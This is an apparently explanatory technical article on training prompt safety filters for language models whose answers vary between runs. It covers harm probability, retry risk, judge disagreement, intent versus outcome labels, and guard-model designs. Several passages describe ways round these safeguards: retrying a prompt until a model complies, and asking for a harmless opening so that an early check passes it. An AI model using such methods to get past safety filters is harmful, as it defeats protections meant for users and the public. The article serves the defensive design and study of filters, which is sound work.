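# Training harm filters when the same prompt sometimes yields harm and sometimes not

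## Why one prompt can have no single harm label

A prompt filter is a classifier that allows or blocks each request to a language model, called the target model, before that model writes anything. The filter is meant to keep the target model's answers safe. To build one, engineers collect prompts, label each one harmful or harmless, and train the classifier to predict the labels of prompts it has not seen.

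Language models choose their words partly at random, so some prompts can lead to harm on one run and not on another. For example, the same model given the same request for the full lyrics of a recent song, which some safety tests count as a copyright harm, may refuse the first time and provide the lyrics the second. A label that records what the model did describes one response rather than the prompt, so "harmless" and "harmful" can both be accurate labels for different runs of the same prompt.

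### From random sampling to a harm probability

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A decoder then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the next step starts from the longer text. If token i has score z_i, its probability is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j, where T is a setting called temperature. The lower the temperature, the more the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring token.

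*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent with four possible next tokens, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The top token has a probability of 87% at temperature 0.5, 64% at temperature 1 and 45% at temperature 2. Over the same temperatures, the probability of the lowest-scoring token, which denies the customer's request, rises from 0.1% to 1.9% to 7.9%. One unusual token near the start can change the rest of the answer, since an answer that opens with an apology tends to continue as a refusal and one that opens with "Sure" tends to continue as help.

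Setting the temperature to zero makes answers vary less between runs, but they often still differ. At this setting the decoder always takes the best-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. However, serving software processes many requests together in a batch, and the make-up of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which affects the rounding. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, this can change which one is picked. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports running one fixed prompt on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, alone and in four different batches. In one of the four batches, the answer departed from the solo answer at token 58. In the greedy runs for *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), only 12% to 58% of responses repeated byte for byte, although the verdict on whether the model had refused changed in only 1.0% to 4.3% of cases.

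A few definitions follow from this. A draw is one output sampled from the target model for a given prompt. A judge, either a person or another language model, reads the draw and labels it 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. The harm probability p(x) is the chance that one draw for prompt x is harmful, at fixed model and sampling settings:

p(x) = Σ P(y | x) · h(x, y)

The sum runs over every possible output y, P(y | x) is the probability that the model writes y, and h(x, y) is 1 if y is harmful and 0 otherwise. A new model version or a different temperature changes P(y | x) and therefore p(x). If a user can retry the prompt, the chance of at least one harmful output in k independent draws, called the k-attempt harm probability, is 1 − (1 − p(x))^k. A prompt with a harm probability of 0.1 therefore has a 65% chance of yielding harm within ten tries.

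Researchers scored prompts over many samples before chat assistants were common. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) took 100,000 sentence openings, sampled 25 continuations of each, and recorded the expected worst toxicity score and the chance that at least one continuation was toxic. The language model GPT-2 had a 48% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25, even when the opening was not toxic.

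### Copying the verdict onto the prompt

Running each prompt once to build a training set takes a twenty-fifth of the compute needed to run it twenty-five times. In *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Reuter and Schulze (2023) sent ChatGPT 10,000 Quora questions once each, used a classifier to mark each response as a refusal or a compliance, and made that mark the question's label. A second classifier, trained on the questions alone, then predicted refusal with 76% accuracy on 985 questions whose responses they had labelled by hand. They predicted refusal rather than harm, but harm labels taken from a single response are made the same way. They expected ChatGPT's randomness to limit the accuracy of such predictions, but doubted that 76% had reached that limit. They suggested querying each prompt several times so that a classifier could predict a likelihood instead of a yes or no.

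Whether a prompt yields harm also depends on the model. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) collected one answer to each of 6,000 prompts from each of seven open models and had a language model judge the answers. They dropped 56 answers without a clear verdict, and 3.66% of the remaining 41,944 were judged harmful. At least one model gave a harmful answer to 509 of the prompts. Exactly one model did so for 159 of these, and all seven did for only 18. A label based on one model's answer would therefore be a poor guide to another's behaviour. It is hard to say how poor, because each model answered each prompt only once, so some of the apparent difference between models may be chance. A single model given the same prompt seven times would also produce a mix of harmful and harmless answers for some prompts.

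Mishra and colleagues keep the prompt, the model's identity and the verdict together in their data. Labelling the prompt with only the verdict discards the probability of harm. Suppose one prompt has a harm probability of 0.02 and another 0.40. A single draw from each will be harmless for both with probability 0.98 × 0.60, or about 59%. The filter then receives the same label for both prompts despite their very different risks. Among a thousand prompts like the riskier one, about 400 will be labelled harmful, so a classifier that recognises them as similar can still learn the rate, but it can't be recovered from any individual prompt's label.

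### How often the verdict changes

How much this matters depends on how many prompts fall between "never harmful" and "always harmful". In *The Instability of Safety* (first posted in December 2025 and revised in October 2026), Larsen (2026) gave the same models the same harmful requests repeatedly. The 876 prompts came from two standard collections, 491 from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench, and were direct requests with no added text designed to defeat the model's safety training. Four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each prompt at four temperatures, with five random seeds per temperature (a seed is the starting value of the random number generator). Each model therefore gave 20 responses per prompt, for a total of 70,080. A language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, classified each response as a refusal, a partial answer with caveats, or compliance.

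Larsen counts a prompt as flipping if its draws did not all receive the same verdict. The last column below covers all 20 draws, and each of the others covers the five seeds at one temperature.

| Prompts that flip (%) | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | All 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
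| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 27.7 |

The flip rates of 18% to 28% come from sorting answers into three verdicts (refusal, partial answer and compliance), but a filter usually needs only two. When Larsen merged partial answers with compliance, the average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 17.8%; merging them with refusals lowered it to 11.4%. The flip rate also rises with the number of draws. A prompt with a harm probability of 0.05 will show mixed verdicts in about 23% of five-draw tests and 64% of twenty-draw tests, so some of the prompts that looked constant would have flipped with more draws. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful output for 1.6% of requests when it produced a single greedy answer, and at least one harmful output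 for 74% of requests when they took 10,000 draws per request.

Higher temperature made verdicts less stable but did not make the models more compliant. Full compliance was rarest at temperature 1.0 (3.0% of answers), perhaps because the text was less coherent and did not address the request.

Larsen also checked how often a single draw from Llama 3.1 8B matches the majority verdict, this time with the larger Llama 3.1 70B as judge. When draws were pooled across temperatures, one draw matched the 20-draw majority for 92.5% of prompts, three draws for 95.1% and ten for 97.8%. When the temperature was fixed, a single draw matched the five-seed majority 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. These figures slightly overstate the agreement, because the single draw is also counted in the majority it is compared with.

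A label taken from a prompt's most common verdict can miss harm that occurs in only some draws. In 20 draws, one request for a copyrighted passage brought 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full compliances. Its label would be 0 because refusal was the most common verdict, yet the model complied fully in 15% of draws. Across the four models, 454 of the 3,504 prompt-and-model pairs produced at least one full compliance in 20 draws. For the median pair among those 454, an attacker would expect to need only two tries to get full compliance.

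Copyright requests account for much of the instability. Larsen sorted prompts into categories by keyword and called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 draws shared a verdict. By that measure, 89.3% of the 112 copyright prompts were unstable, against 22% of hacking prompts and none of the 15 on self-harm. The exact percentages are uncertain because the categories may overlap. They imply about 132 unstable prompts in copyright, hacking and misinformation alone, but the study's least stable set of results had only about 125 in total. Even so, the gap between copyright and the other categories is too wide for overlap to explain. Verdicts would probably flip much less often in a pool with few copyright requests.

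All four models are small by current standards, and there is little evidence on large ones. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 Chat, a commercial model, scored a pseudo-scientific statement on some runs at temperature zero and refused to on others. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) measured consistency across rewordings of a request, not repeated draws of one wording, and found 87% to 89% for two Claude models and 75% for GPT-5.2. Each request had three wordings with one answer to each, so its refusal rate could only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. The design could therefore hardly have found requests with rates between 40% and 60%, yet Gondil concludes that real ambiguity is rare because almost no request fell in that range.

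### Sampling, judge mistakes and disputes about harm

Some of these flips come from the judge rather than the target model. In Larsen's study, a Llama judge and a Claude judge labelled the same 35,005 answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B and agreed on 89.1% of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62. Most of the agreement was on refusals. The Llama judge found full compliance in 1,955 answers and the Claude judge in 2,915, with only 1,417 in common. If full compliance counts as harm, the estimated average harm probability is 5.6% with the Llama judge's labels and 8.3% with the Claude judge's.

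Judge error is easier to see when the target model gives identical answers to a prompt, because the model's sampling cannot explain mixed verdicts on them. Larsen selected prompts whose five greedy answers were byte-identical. The Claude judge still gave mixed verdicts on 1 of 643 such prompts for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5, so at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature zero came from the judge. The judge ran at temperature 1.0, so its own sampling probably contributed.

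Judges can also err systematically. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six model judges the same answers in six languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety verdicts on violent requests were fairly consistent across languages, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.80. Agreement was 0.46 for automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance. Statistical correction can remove part of such error if someone has measured how often the judge marks harmful answers safe and safe answers harmful. Measuring this requires an agreed right answer.

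Often a prompt has no single correct harm label. In the same experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the regulated-advice answers unsafe on the ground that a language model should not give such advice at all, while other judges marked them safe. Haiku applied a different rule fairly consistently, so calling its labels mistakes would only mean siding with the other judges. Human annotators also disagree. Two annotators who read the same 1,050 answers for Mishra and colleagues found 161 and 103 of them harmful. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), where annotators rated prompts chosen for being borderline, kappa was 0.55. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), a test of audio-visual models, breaks down 39 cases in which a panel of model judges and a panel of humans disagreed about harm. Of these, 24 were over borderline severity, 10 were over cultural context, and only 5 were plain errors by the models.

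*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) further divides disagreement among annotators by cause. Some annotators misunderstand the task. Some face a vague policy, such as a ban on "offensive language" that doesn't say whether a teacher may quote it. Others understand the policy but hold different values. A majority vote, the usual way to settle a label, hides the cause.

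Someone building a training set can separate the sources of variation by changing one thing at a time. Rerunning the judge on the same text shows the judge's random error. Drawing new answers with the same judge adds variation from the target model's sampling. Having several people apply a written policy to the same text, then discuss the cases where they disagree, shows where the policy is unclear or contested. These sources also need different remedies. A hundred draws will give a good estimate of how often a model prints the song lyrics, but someone must still decide whether printing them counts as harm, and until then p(x) has no definite value to estimate.

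## Choosing what the filter should predict

A written policy settles which answers count as harmful. But a prompt filter decides before there is an answer, so its builders must also choose which fact about the prompt it should learn to predict. There are five main candidates:

- The intent label is 1 if the prompt asks for something harmful, whatever a model answers.
- The outcome label is 1 if the judge found one particular draw harmful.
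- The harm probability, p(x), is the chance that a draw is harmful.
- The k-attempt harm probability is the chance of at least one harmful draw in k.
- "Could ever yield harm" is 1 if p(x) is above zero.

Suppose a policy counts printing copyrighted lyrics as harm, and a model prints them in 2% of its answers to a certain request. The intent label is 1, and the outcome label is 0 for 98% of sampled answers. The harm probability is 0.02, the chance of harm in fifty attempts is 64%, and the "could ever" label is 1. A filter that blocks requests scoring above 0.5 would block this one if it predicted the intent label, the chance of harm in fifty attempts, or the "could ever" label. It would usually pass the request under the other two targets.

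### What retries do to the numbers

The k-attempt harm probability is 1 − (1 − p)^k because k independent draws are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^k. When k × p is far below 1, this probability is close to k × p.

| Harm probability of one draw | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 39% |
| 0.02 | 18% | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 0.40 | 99.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

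The first two prompts both look fairly safe on a single try, but the risk grows much faster with repeated tries for one than for the other. A user needs 35 attempts for an even chance of harm from the prompt with a 0.02 chance of harm per attempt, and 1,386 for the one with a 0.0005 chance.

For any fixed k, the k-attempt probability rises with p(x), so both targets rank prompts in the same order. Builders therefore don't need a separate filter for each k and can allow for retries when they set the blocking threshold. But they need care when converting scores into k-attempt probabilities, because a score can be correct on average without being correct for each prompt. Suppose a filter gives a thousand prompts a score of 0.02, which is correct on average. Fifty attempts at each will produce harm from about 640 prompts if every prompt has a harm probability of 0.02, but from only 20 if those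 20 always yield harm and the other 980 never do.

The formula also assumes independent draws from a fixed prompt. A user who rewords the request after each refusal sends different prompts, each with its own p(x).

Predicting whether at least one answer will be harmful suits harms that a single answer completes, such as printing song lyrics. It suits harms that require many such answers less well. In the system card for GPT-5.6 (2026), the safety report published with that model, OpenAI hypothesises that someone trying to build a biological or chemical weapon would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. The company is therefore less concerned about a single answer that gets past one layer of defence. Suppose a project needs ten different harmful answers, each with a harm probability of 0.02, and the user can try for each one fifty times. The user has about a 64% chance of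 getting any given answer at least once, but the chance of getting all ten is 0.64^10, or about 1%, if the steps are independent.

"Could ever yield harm" is the k-attempt target with no limit on k. It gives a prompt with a harm probability of one in a billion the same label as one with a probability of 0.40, and no number of harmless draws can prove that a prompt could never yield harm.

### The case for intent labels

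An annotator can assign an intent label by reading the prompt, without running any model. The label therefore stays valid when the developer replaces the target model, several models can share one training set, and work on the filter can start before the target model exists. The annotator also has the same information as the filter, whereas an outcome label depends partly on randomness in how the target model samples its response, which no prompt filter could predict.

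Intent labels can also make the filter a more independent safeguard. A filter that learns from outcomes will learn to pass requests that the target model reliably refuses, leaving the refusal as the only protection. If someone finds a phrasing that defeats the refusal and the filter has no training examples like it, the filter may fail too. OpenAI trains GPT-5.6's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make their errors less correlated.

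The user's goal often separates a dangerous request from an innocent one. *Paved with True Intents* gives the examples of a malicious request hidden in a fictional story and a harmless question that contains alarming words. The paper collects human-written descriptions of the goal behind each of 1,275 difficult prompts and trains classifiers to state the goal before giving a verdict. One of these classifiers had the best average score across five benchmarks of all the systems compared. The benchmarks scored verdicts on prompts, so the result is evidence that describing the goal helps predict a prompt's label, but it doesn't show how often a model's answers cause harm.

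Intent labels are stable across models but less stable across annotators. The new labels in that study matched the original dataset's labels for only 72% of borderline prompts, though agreement on ordinary prompts is probably higher.

### The case for outcome labels

Outcome labels measure the harm the filter is meant to prevent. They don't flag prompts that look bad but get harmless answers, and they can flag innocent-looking prompts that get harmful ones, such as the non-toxic sentence openings that led GPT-2 to produce toxic text.

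*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how much a judgment of intent can depend on wording. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, gave the company's o3 model two prompts that asked for the same technical details about igniting a firework compound from a distance. o3, which was trained to refuse malicious requests, answered the neutrally worded prompt in full and refused the more suspicious-sounding one, although a user could do the same things with the answer in either case. The researchers call intent "relatively subjective" and note that their own intent classifier marks some prompts malicious that arguably have legitimate uses.

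With GPT-5, OpenAI moved from training refusals based on intent to what it calls safe completions, where the reward for each answer is its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score. A model trained this way can answer a question about car thieves' methods with a broad overview that leaves out anything that would help someone steal a car. A filter trained on intent labels might block that question, and the user would miss an answer the developer had trained the model to give. OpenAI kept one rule about intent, which is that the model should refuse a user who clearly states a wish to do harm, even if it would otherwise provide the information.

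To get outcome labels, someone has to run the target model and judge its answers, and the labels apply only to that model. Each label is also a random draw, though the average over many draws is p(x). Some of this work may already be done, because developers often collect repeated answers when they test a model. Yuan and colleagues graded four completions for each of roughly 9,000 prompts taken from ChatGPT traffic.

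For a filter that guards one known model, p(x) is the most useful of the five targets. Builders can estimate it from outcome labels and, with the care described above, convert it to the probability of harm over any number of attempts. Intent labels are better when the target model doesn't exist yet, or when an operator wants to block a request regardless of how the model would respond.

### What current filters learn from

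Builders of current guard models, which are classifiers that screen prompts, answers or both, mostly label prompts by intent. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) counts a prompt as unsafe if it raises a potentially harmful topic or tries to elicit an unsafe answer, and an answer as unsafe if it delivers harmful information or advice. Of the 1.19 million training examples, 41% are prompts and 59% are answers. Safety-trained models rarely produce unsafe answers, so the team generated them with base models, which lack that training. The mix of safe and unsafe answers therefore does not reflect how often any deployed model causes harm.

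Other guard models also treat the prompt and the answer separately. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, describes PolyGuard and NemotronGuard, which each give one verdict on the prompt, another on the answer, and a third on whether the answer is a refusal. The prompt and the answer often have different labels. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examined 21,286 answers to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, a training set for guard models. Of these, 10,651 were refusals, all labeled "unharmful", so at least half of the examples pair a harmful prompt with an unharmful answer.

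The prompt classifiers that Anthropic and Google have described also learn from the content of the request. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which Anthropic wrote rules listing permitted and forbidden topics and a language model generated example requests to match, so the rules determine each prompt's label. A separate classifier reads the answer as the target model writes it and predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor system, in which Anthropic replaced the prompt classifier with one that reads the prompt and then the answer as it appears. The component that uses the least compute reads the target model's internal state, and its training data has one label for each prompt and answer together.

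*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes small classifiers trained on the internal state of Gemini 2.5 Flash after it had read a prompt. Cybersecurity experts labelled the short attack prompts and the legitimate security questions that resembled them. For one test set, in which another model had disguised attacks as stories, the researchers checked that Gemini's answers were harmful, because the disguise might have turned an attack into an innocent request. Their findings informed classifiers that Google now runs on Gemini. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists system-level safety classifiers and classifiers that read the model's internal state among the company's defences, but does not describe how the company labels their training data.

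Filters trained on outcomes are mostly research prototypes, such as Reuter and Schulze's early refusal predictor. *ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collected one complete answer per prompt from each of two target models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. It used three judge models to label the answers and kept only those on which all three agreed. Its classifier bases its prediction on the target model's internal state just after the first token, so it acts slightly later than a prompt filter.

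### Prompt labels against outcomes in seven models

Mishra and colleagues compared prompt labels with outcome labels on the 41,944 answers in their seven-model corpus. The prompt labels came from the four datasets that supplied the prompts, and the outcome labels came from a judge model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The two labels matched on 50.46% of the answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.06, barely better than chance.

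Most of this disagreement comes from the rarity of harm. The datasets marked 53% of the prompts malicious, but only 3.66% of the answers were harmful, so agreement could not have exceeded 50.7% even if every harmful answer had come from a prompt marked malicious. The published totals imply that 96% to 98% of harmful answers did. About 7% of the answers to malicious prompts were harmful, compared with 0.2% or 0.3% of the answers to benign ones. The prompt labels were therefore a good guide to where harm was possible, but if a filter had used them to decide what to block, at least 93% of the answers it blocked would have been harmless.

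"Malicious" also has two meanings in this corpus. It means a harmful instruction for the 520 prompts from AdvBench, and a prompt injection, which is text that tries to override the instructions a model's operator has given it, for the other 2,658. An injection can succeed without causing harm, for example by getting a shop's chatbot to write a poem. Five in six of the malicious labels mark prompt injections, so the 50.46% figure is a poor estimate of how often intent and outcome labels agree in general.

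The models' overall rates of harm ranged from 1.5% of answers for Qwen 2.5 14B to 6.19% for Gemma 3 27B. Each model gave about 6,000 answers, so chance cannot explain that gap. Differences on individual prompts are harder to establish from one answer per model. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful answer from at least one model, only 18 drew one from all seven, but chance can produce such a pattern. If all seven models had the same 0.3 probability of answering a prompt harmfully, exactly one would do so about 25% of the time, and all seven would do so only about once in 4,600 times.

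Some of the differences between models on individual prompts must be real, however. On 43 prompts, all three Gemma models gave harmful answers and no other model did. If the models were interchangeable, only one in 35 prompts with exactly three harmful answers would show that pattern. At most 332 prompts had exactly three, so chance would account for fewer than ten of the 43. Measuring how much the models differ on a given prompt would require sampling each model repeatedly.

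### How much the prompt alone can predict

Mishra and colleagues then tested how well five existing classifiers predicted the outcome labels. They measured this with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful answers that are flagged) over all thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing would score about 0.036, the share of harmful answers in the test set.

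As released, the classifiers did poorly. Their AUPRC was between 0.04 and 0.30 with the prompt alone, and their precision was at most 0.50 even with the answer. The researchers then trained each classifier on prompts and answers with outcome labels, and tested it with and without the answer.

| After training on outcome labels | AUPRC, prompt only | AUPRC, with answer | Precision, prompt only | Precision, with answer | Recall, prompt only | Recall, with answer |
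|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 0.683 | 0.465 | 0.644 | 0.610 | 0.755 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 | 0.459 | 0.613 | 0.667 | 0.751 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.052 | 0.885 | 0.071 | 0.749 | 0.851 | 0.876 |
| WildGuard | 0.379 | 0.685 | 0.490 | 0.576 | 0.590 | 0.759 |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 | 0.478 | 0.603 | 0.614 | 0.715 |

Four of the five classifiers got useful information from the prompt alone, but more than half of what they flagged was harmless. The prompt-only scores probably understate what a prompt filter can do, because the researchers trained every classifier on prompts with answers and withheld the answers only at test time. Llama Guard's score fell to 0.052, probably because it had come to rely so heavily on the answer.

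Part of the gap would remain for any filter that reads only the prompt and serves all seven models, because it must treat a prompt the same way whichever model will answer. Even with every result known in advance, a filter that blocked the 350 prompts with at least two harmful answers would stop 90% of the harmful answers in the corpus, but 44% of the answers it blocked would be harmless. A filter built for one model would avoid the errors caused by differences between models, but not those caused by random variation in that model's answers.

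### How early the answer gives the outcome away

The researchers also tested the trained classifiers on only the beginning of each answer, lengthening it in steps of 10% of the full answer. With the first 30%, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their full-answer AUPRC. Four of the five got most of their improvement from the first 10%. Llama Guard's AUPRC rose from about 0.05 with no answer to about 0.78 with the first 30% and 0.885 with the full answer.

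The first words sampled in a response partly determine whether it will be harmful. A harm probability of 0.40 might fall almost to zero after an opening apology or rise well above 0.40 after "Sure", but a prompt filter has to classify the prompt before the response begins.

Wang and colleagues made their prediction after a single token. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranged from 64 to 83 out of 100 across five benchmarks and two target models. When they trained on one benchmark and tested on the others, the average F1 score fell to between 42 and 72. The model's internal state after the first token also contains information about the prompt, so these scores do not show how much the token itself improves the prediction.

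Waiting for the first words of the answer has drawbacks. The user may read some harmful text before the system stops the answer, unless the system briefly holds back the opening. An attacker could also ask for a harmless introduction to get past an early check. Mishra and colleagues suggest keeping prompt filters for the most severe categories of harm. They did not run a complete system that stops answers midway, so they have no figures for how many harmless answers it would cut off or how much harmful text it would let through.

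### What must be fixed before p(x) has a value

Because p(x) depends on the system that answers, anyone who reports it has to say which system they mean.

The builders should record the exact version of the model, because its name is not precise enough. OpenAI notes in an earlier edition of the GPT-5.6 system card that its comparison figures for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those it published before. The builders should also record the rest of the model's input, including the system prompt (the operator's instructions that come before the user's message) and any earlier messages in the conversation. The same question could have very different harm probabilities under a system prompt for a children's tutor and one for a security research tool.

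Builders must also fix the temperature and any setting that excludes unlikely tokens. For models that reason before they answer, the amount of reasoning matters too. Performance changes with reasoning effort, so OpenAI now reports some results as a curve across effort levels.

Another choice is whether p(x) describes the model alone or the whole product. OpenAI runs its tests for disallowed content without system-level safeguards, to check the model's own behaviour. If a second classifier stops some harmful answers before users receive them, the product's harm probability is lower than the model's. A prompt filter trained on the model's own answers would then block some prompts whose harmful answers the second classifier would have stopped.

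Calculating the k-attempt harm probability requires knowing how many times a user can try, while p(x) does not depend on that number. A product that allows ten regenerations of an answer gives the user eleven draws, so a prompt with a 0.02 probability of harm per draw has about a 20% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. If users can also paste the same prompt into a new conversation, the limit on regenerations does not determine k, and the builders have to estimate it from how often people try again.

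## What learning theory says about labels drawn by chance

Even when every prompt has a definite harm probability, each outcome label records only one draw. We can treat the label as a sample from that probability, in which case the filter should learn the probability, or as a true label that chance has sometimes reversed, in which case it should learn to predict the true label. The choice makes little difference for a filter that blocks at a harm probability of one half, but a great deal for one that blocks at 1%.

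### Learning a probability from yes-or-no labels

Kearns and Schapire's *Efficient Distribution-Free Learning of Probabilistic Concepts* (1994, first presented in 1990) develops a theory of learning probabilities from labels drawn by chance. A probabilistic concept is a function c that gives every input x a number between 0 and 1. The learner receives pairs (x, b), where b is 1 with probability c(x) and 0 otherwise, but never sees c(x). Similarly, a weather forecaster may predict a 70% chance of rain but sees only whether it rains. For a prompt filter, x is the prompt, b is the outcome label and c(x) is the harm probability p(x).

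Chance enters their examples in different ways. The weather may be deterministic, but the forecaster measures too little of it to be certain. A borderline student's admission to college depends on which officer reads the file. Whether a stool is a chair depends on whom you ask. The mathematics is the same in each case, which is convenient but can mislead people who build filters. If different judges label different draws, c(x) becomes the chance that a randomly chosen judge calls a random draw harmful, which mixes the model's randomness with the judges' disagreements.

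The theory extends probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984 and Servedio surveys in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025). A PAC learner sees random labelled examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must produce a rule that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new inputs from the same source. The δ allows for an unlucky sample and the ε for rare inputs that the sample missed. In Valiant's model, each input has one correct label. Kearns and Schapire dropped that assumption. Even a perfect learner will then mispredict some labels, so they needed new definitions of success.

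Their easier goal is to find a good decision rule. A decision rule predicts 0 or 1 for each input, and its error is the chance that it mispredicts the label of a random example. It is ε-good if its error is within ε of the lowest error any rule can achieve.

The harder goal is to learn a good model of probability, a function h that outputs a number between 0 and 1. It is (ε, γ)-good if h(x) differs from the true probability c(x) by more than γ on at most a fraction ε of inputs. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.02, for example, the scores are within 0.02 of the true probability for at least 99% of prompts.

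The decision rule that is wrong least often predicts harm only when a prompt's harm probability p is above 1/2, because a prediction of 1 is wrong with probability 1 − p and a prediction of 0 is wrong with probability p. This rule is a poor filter because it passes even a prompt that yields harm in 40% of draws. In the seven-model corpus of Mishra and colleagues, only 3.66% of answers were harmful, so a filter that passed every prompt would still agree with 96.34% of the outcome labels.

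Kearns and Schapire give a short proof that a good model of probability always gives a good decision rule. For a prompt where the model's estimate h is within γ of the true probability c, the proof thresholds both at 1/2.

- If c(x) is more than γ away from 1/2, then h(x) is on the same side of 1/2 and the two predictions agree.
- If c(x) is within γ of 1/2, the predictions may differ. The better one is right with probability at most 1/2 + γ and the other with probability at least 1/2 − γ, so the extra error is at most 2γ.
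- On the remaining prompts, at most a fraction ε of the total, the extra error is at most 1.

Thresholding h at 1/2 therefore gives a rule whose error is within ε + 2γ of the best. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.02, the gap is at most 0.05.

The decision rule with the lowest expected error rate does not determine the harm probabilities, because it gives the same answer for prompts with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.40. A builder who considers one harmful answer as bad as 99 needlessly blocked harmless ones should block every prompt with a harm probability above 0.01, so the filter has to distinguish those two prompts.

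### The accuracy that a low threshold demands

An error of 0.02 in the score does little damage when the threshold is 1/2. When the threshold is 0.01, the same error can make the filter block a prompt that never yields harm, or pass one that yields harm in 2.5% of draws. A filter with a threshold of 0.01 needs scores accurate to perhaps 0.001, at least for prompts near the threshold.

Training usually reduces an average error, and a small average doesn't guarantee a small error on nearly every prompt. Kearns and Schapire show how small the average must be. Let e₂ be the mean of (h(x) − c(x))² over all prompts. If more than a fraction ε of prompts had errors above γ, those prompts alone would push e₂ above ε × γ². So e₂ must be at most ε × γ² to guarantee an (ε, γ)-good model. For an error within 0.001 on 99% of prompts, that limit is 0.01 × 0.001², or 10⁻⁸.

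A bound on mean squared error looser than 10⁻⁸ cannot guarantee the target, which is an error of at most 0.001 on at least 99% of prompts. A filter that is off by slightly more than 0.001 on slightly more than 1% of prompts, and perfect elsewhere, misses the target with a mean squared error barely above 10⁻⁸. A filter can also meet the target with a mean squared error of up to about 0.01, if it is badly wrong on 1% of prompts and accurate on the rest. Mean squared error is therefore a crude check of accuracy near a low threshold.

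The error e₂ is also hard to measure because the builder can compare scores only with outcome labels, not with p(x) itself. The mean squared difference between scores and labels equals e₂ plus the average of p(x)(1 − p(x)). The second term comes from the randomness of the draws, and no filter can reduce it. At p = 0.01 it is 0.0099, about a million times the 10⁻⁸ the builder is trying to detect.

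Kearns and Schapire prove that an efficient method for reaching a small mean squared error can be turned into an efficient method for finding an (ε, γ)-good model, and the reverse. They also cite a proof that the same is true of a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, which ordinary cross-entropy training reduces. A method counts as efficient here even if its running time grows as a large fixed power of 1/ε and 1/γ. Replacing a target of ε with εγ² is therefore a minor change in the theory, even though it makes the target a million times stricter when γ is 0.001.

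One of their algorithms shows how a single label per prompt can be enough and how much data precise estimates require. Suppose p(x) never falls as some known number, such as an existing classifier's suspicion score, rises. The algorithm sorts the labelled prompts by that number, divides the list into blocks of equal size and estimates p(x) for every prompt in a block as the share of 1s in that block. The estimate can go badly wrong only where p(x) climbs steeply within a block. Since p(x) can climb by at most 1 over the whole list, it can climb steeply in only a few blocks, and if the blocks are small enough, those few hold few prompts.

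With δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 70 million as a sufficient number of labels to get within 0.1 on 90% of prompts, and about 10¹⁴ to get within 0.001 on 99% of them. These amounts suffice for any distribution of prompts and any rising curve, so a real filter should need far fewer. Still, the increase by a factor of more than a million is a reason for caution about thresholds near zero.

### True labels with errors at a constant rate

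The older theory of label noise starts from a different picture. Each input has a correct label, and a random process sometimes reverses it before the learner sees it. The flip rate is the probability of a reversal. (It has nothing to do with Larsen's count of prompts that "flip", which are those whose draws received mixed verdicts.)

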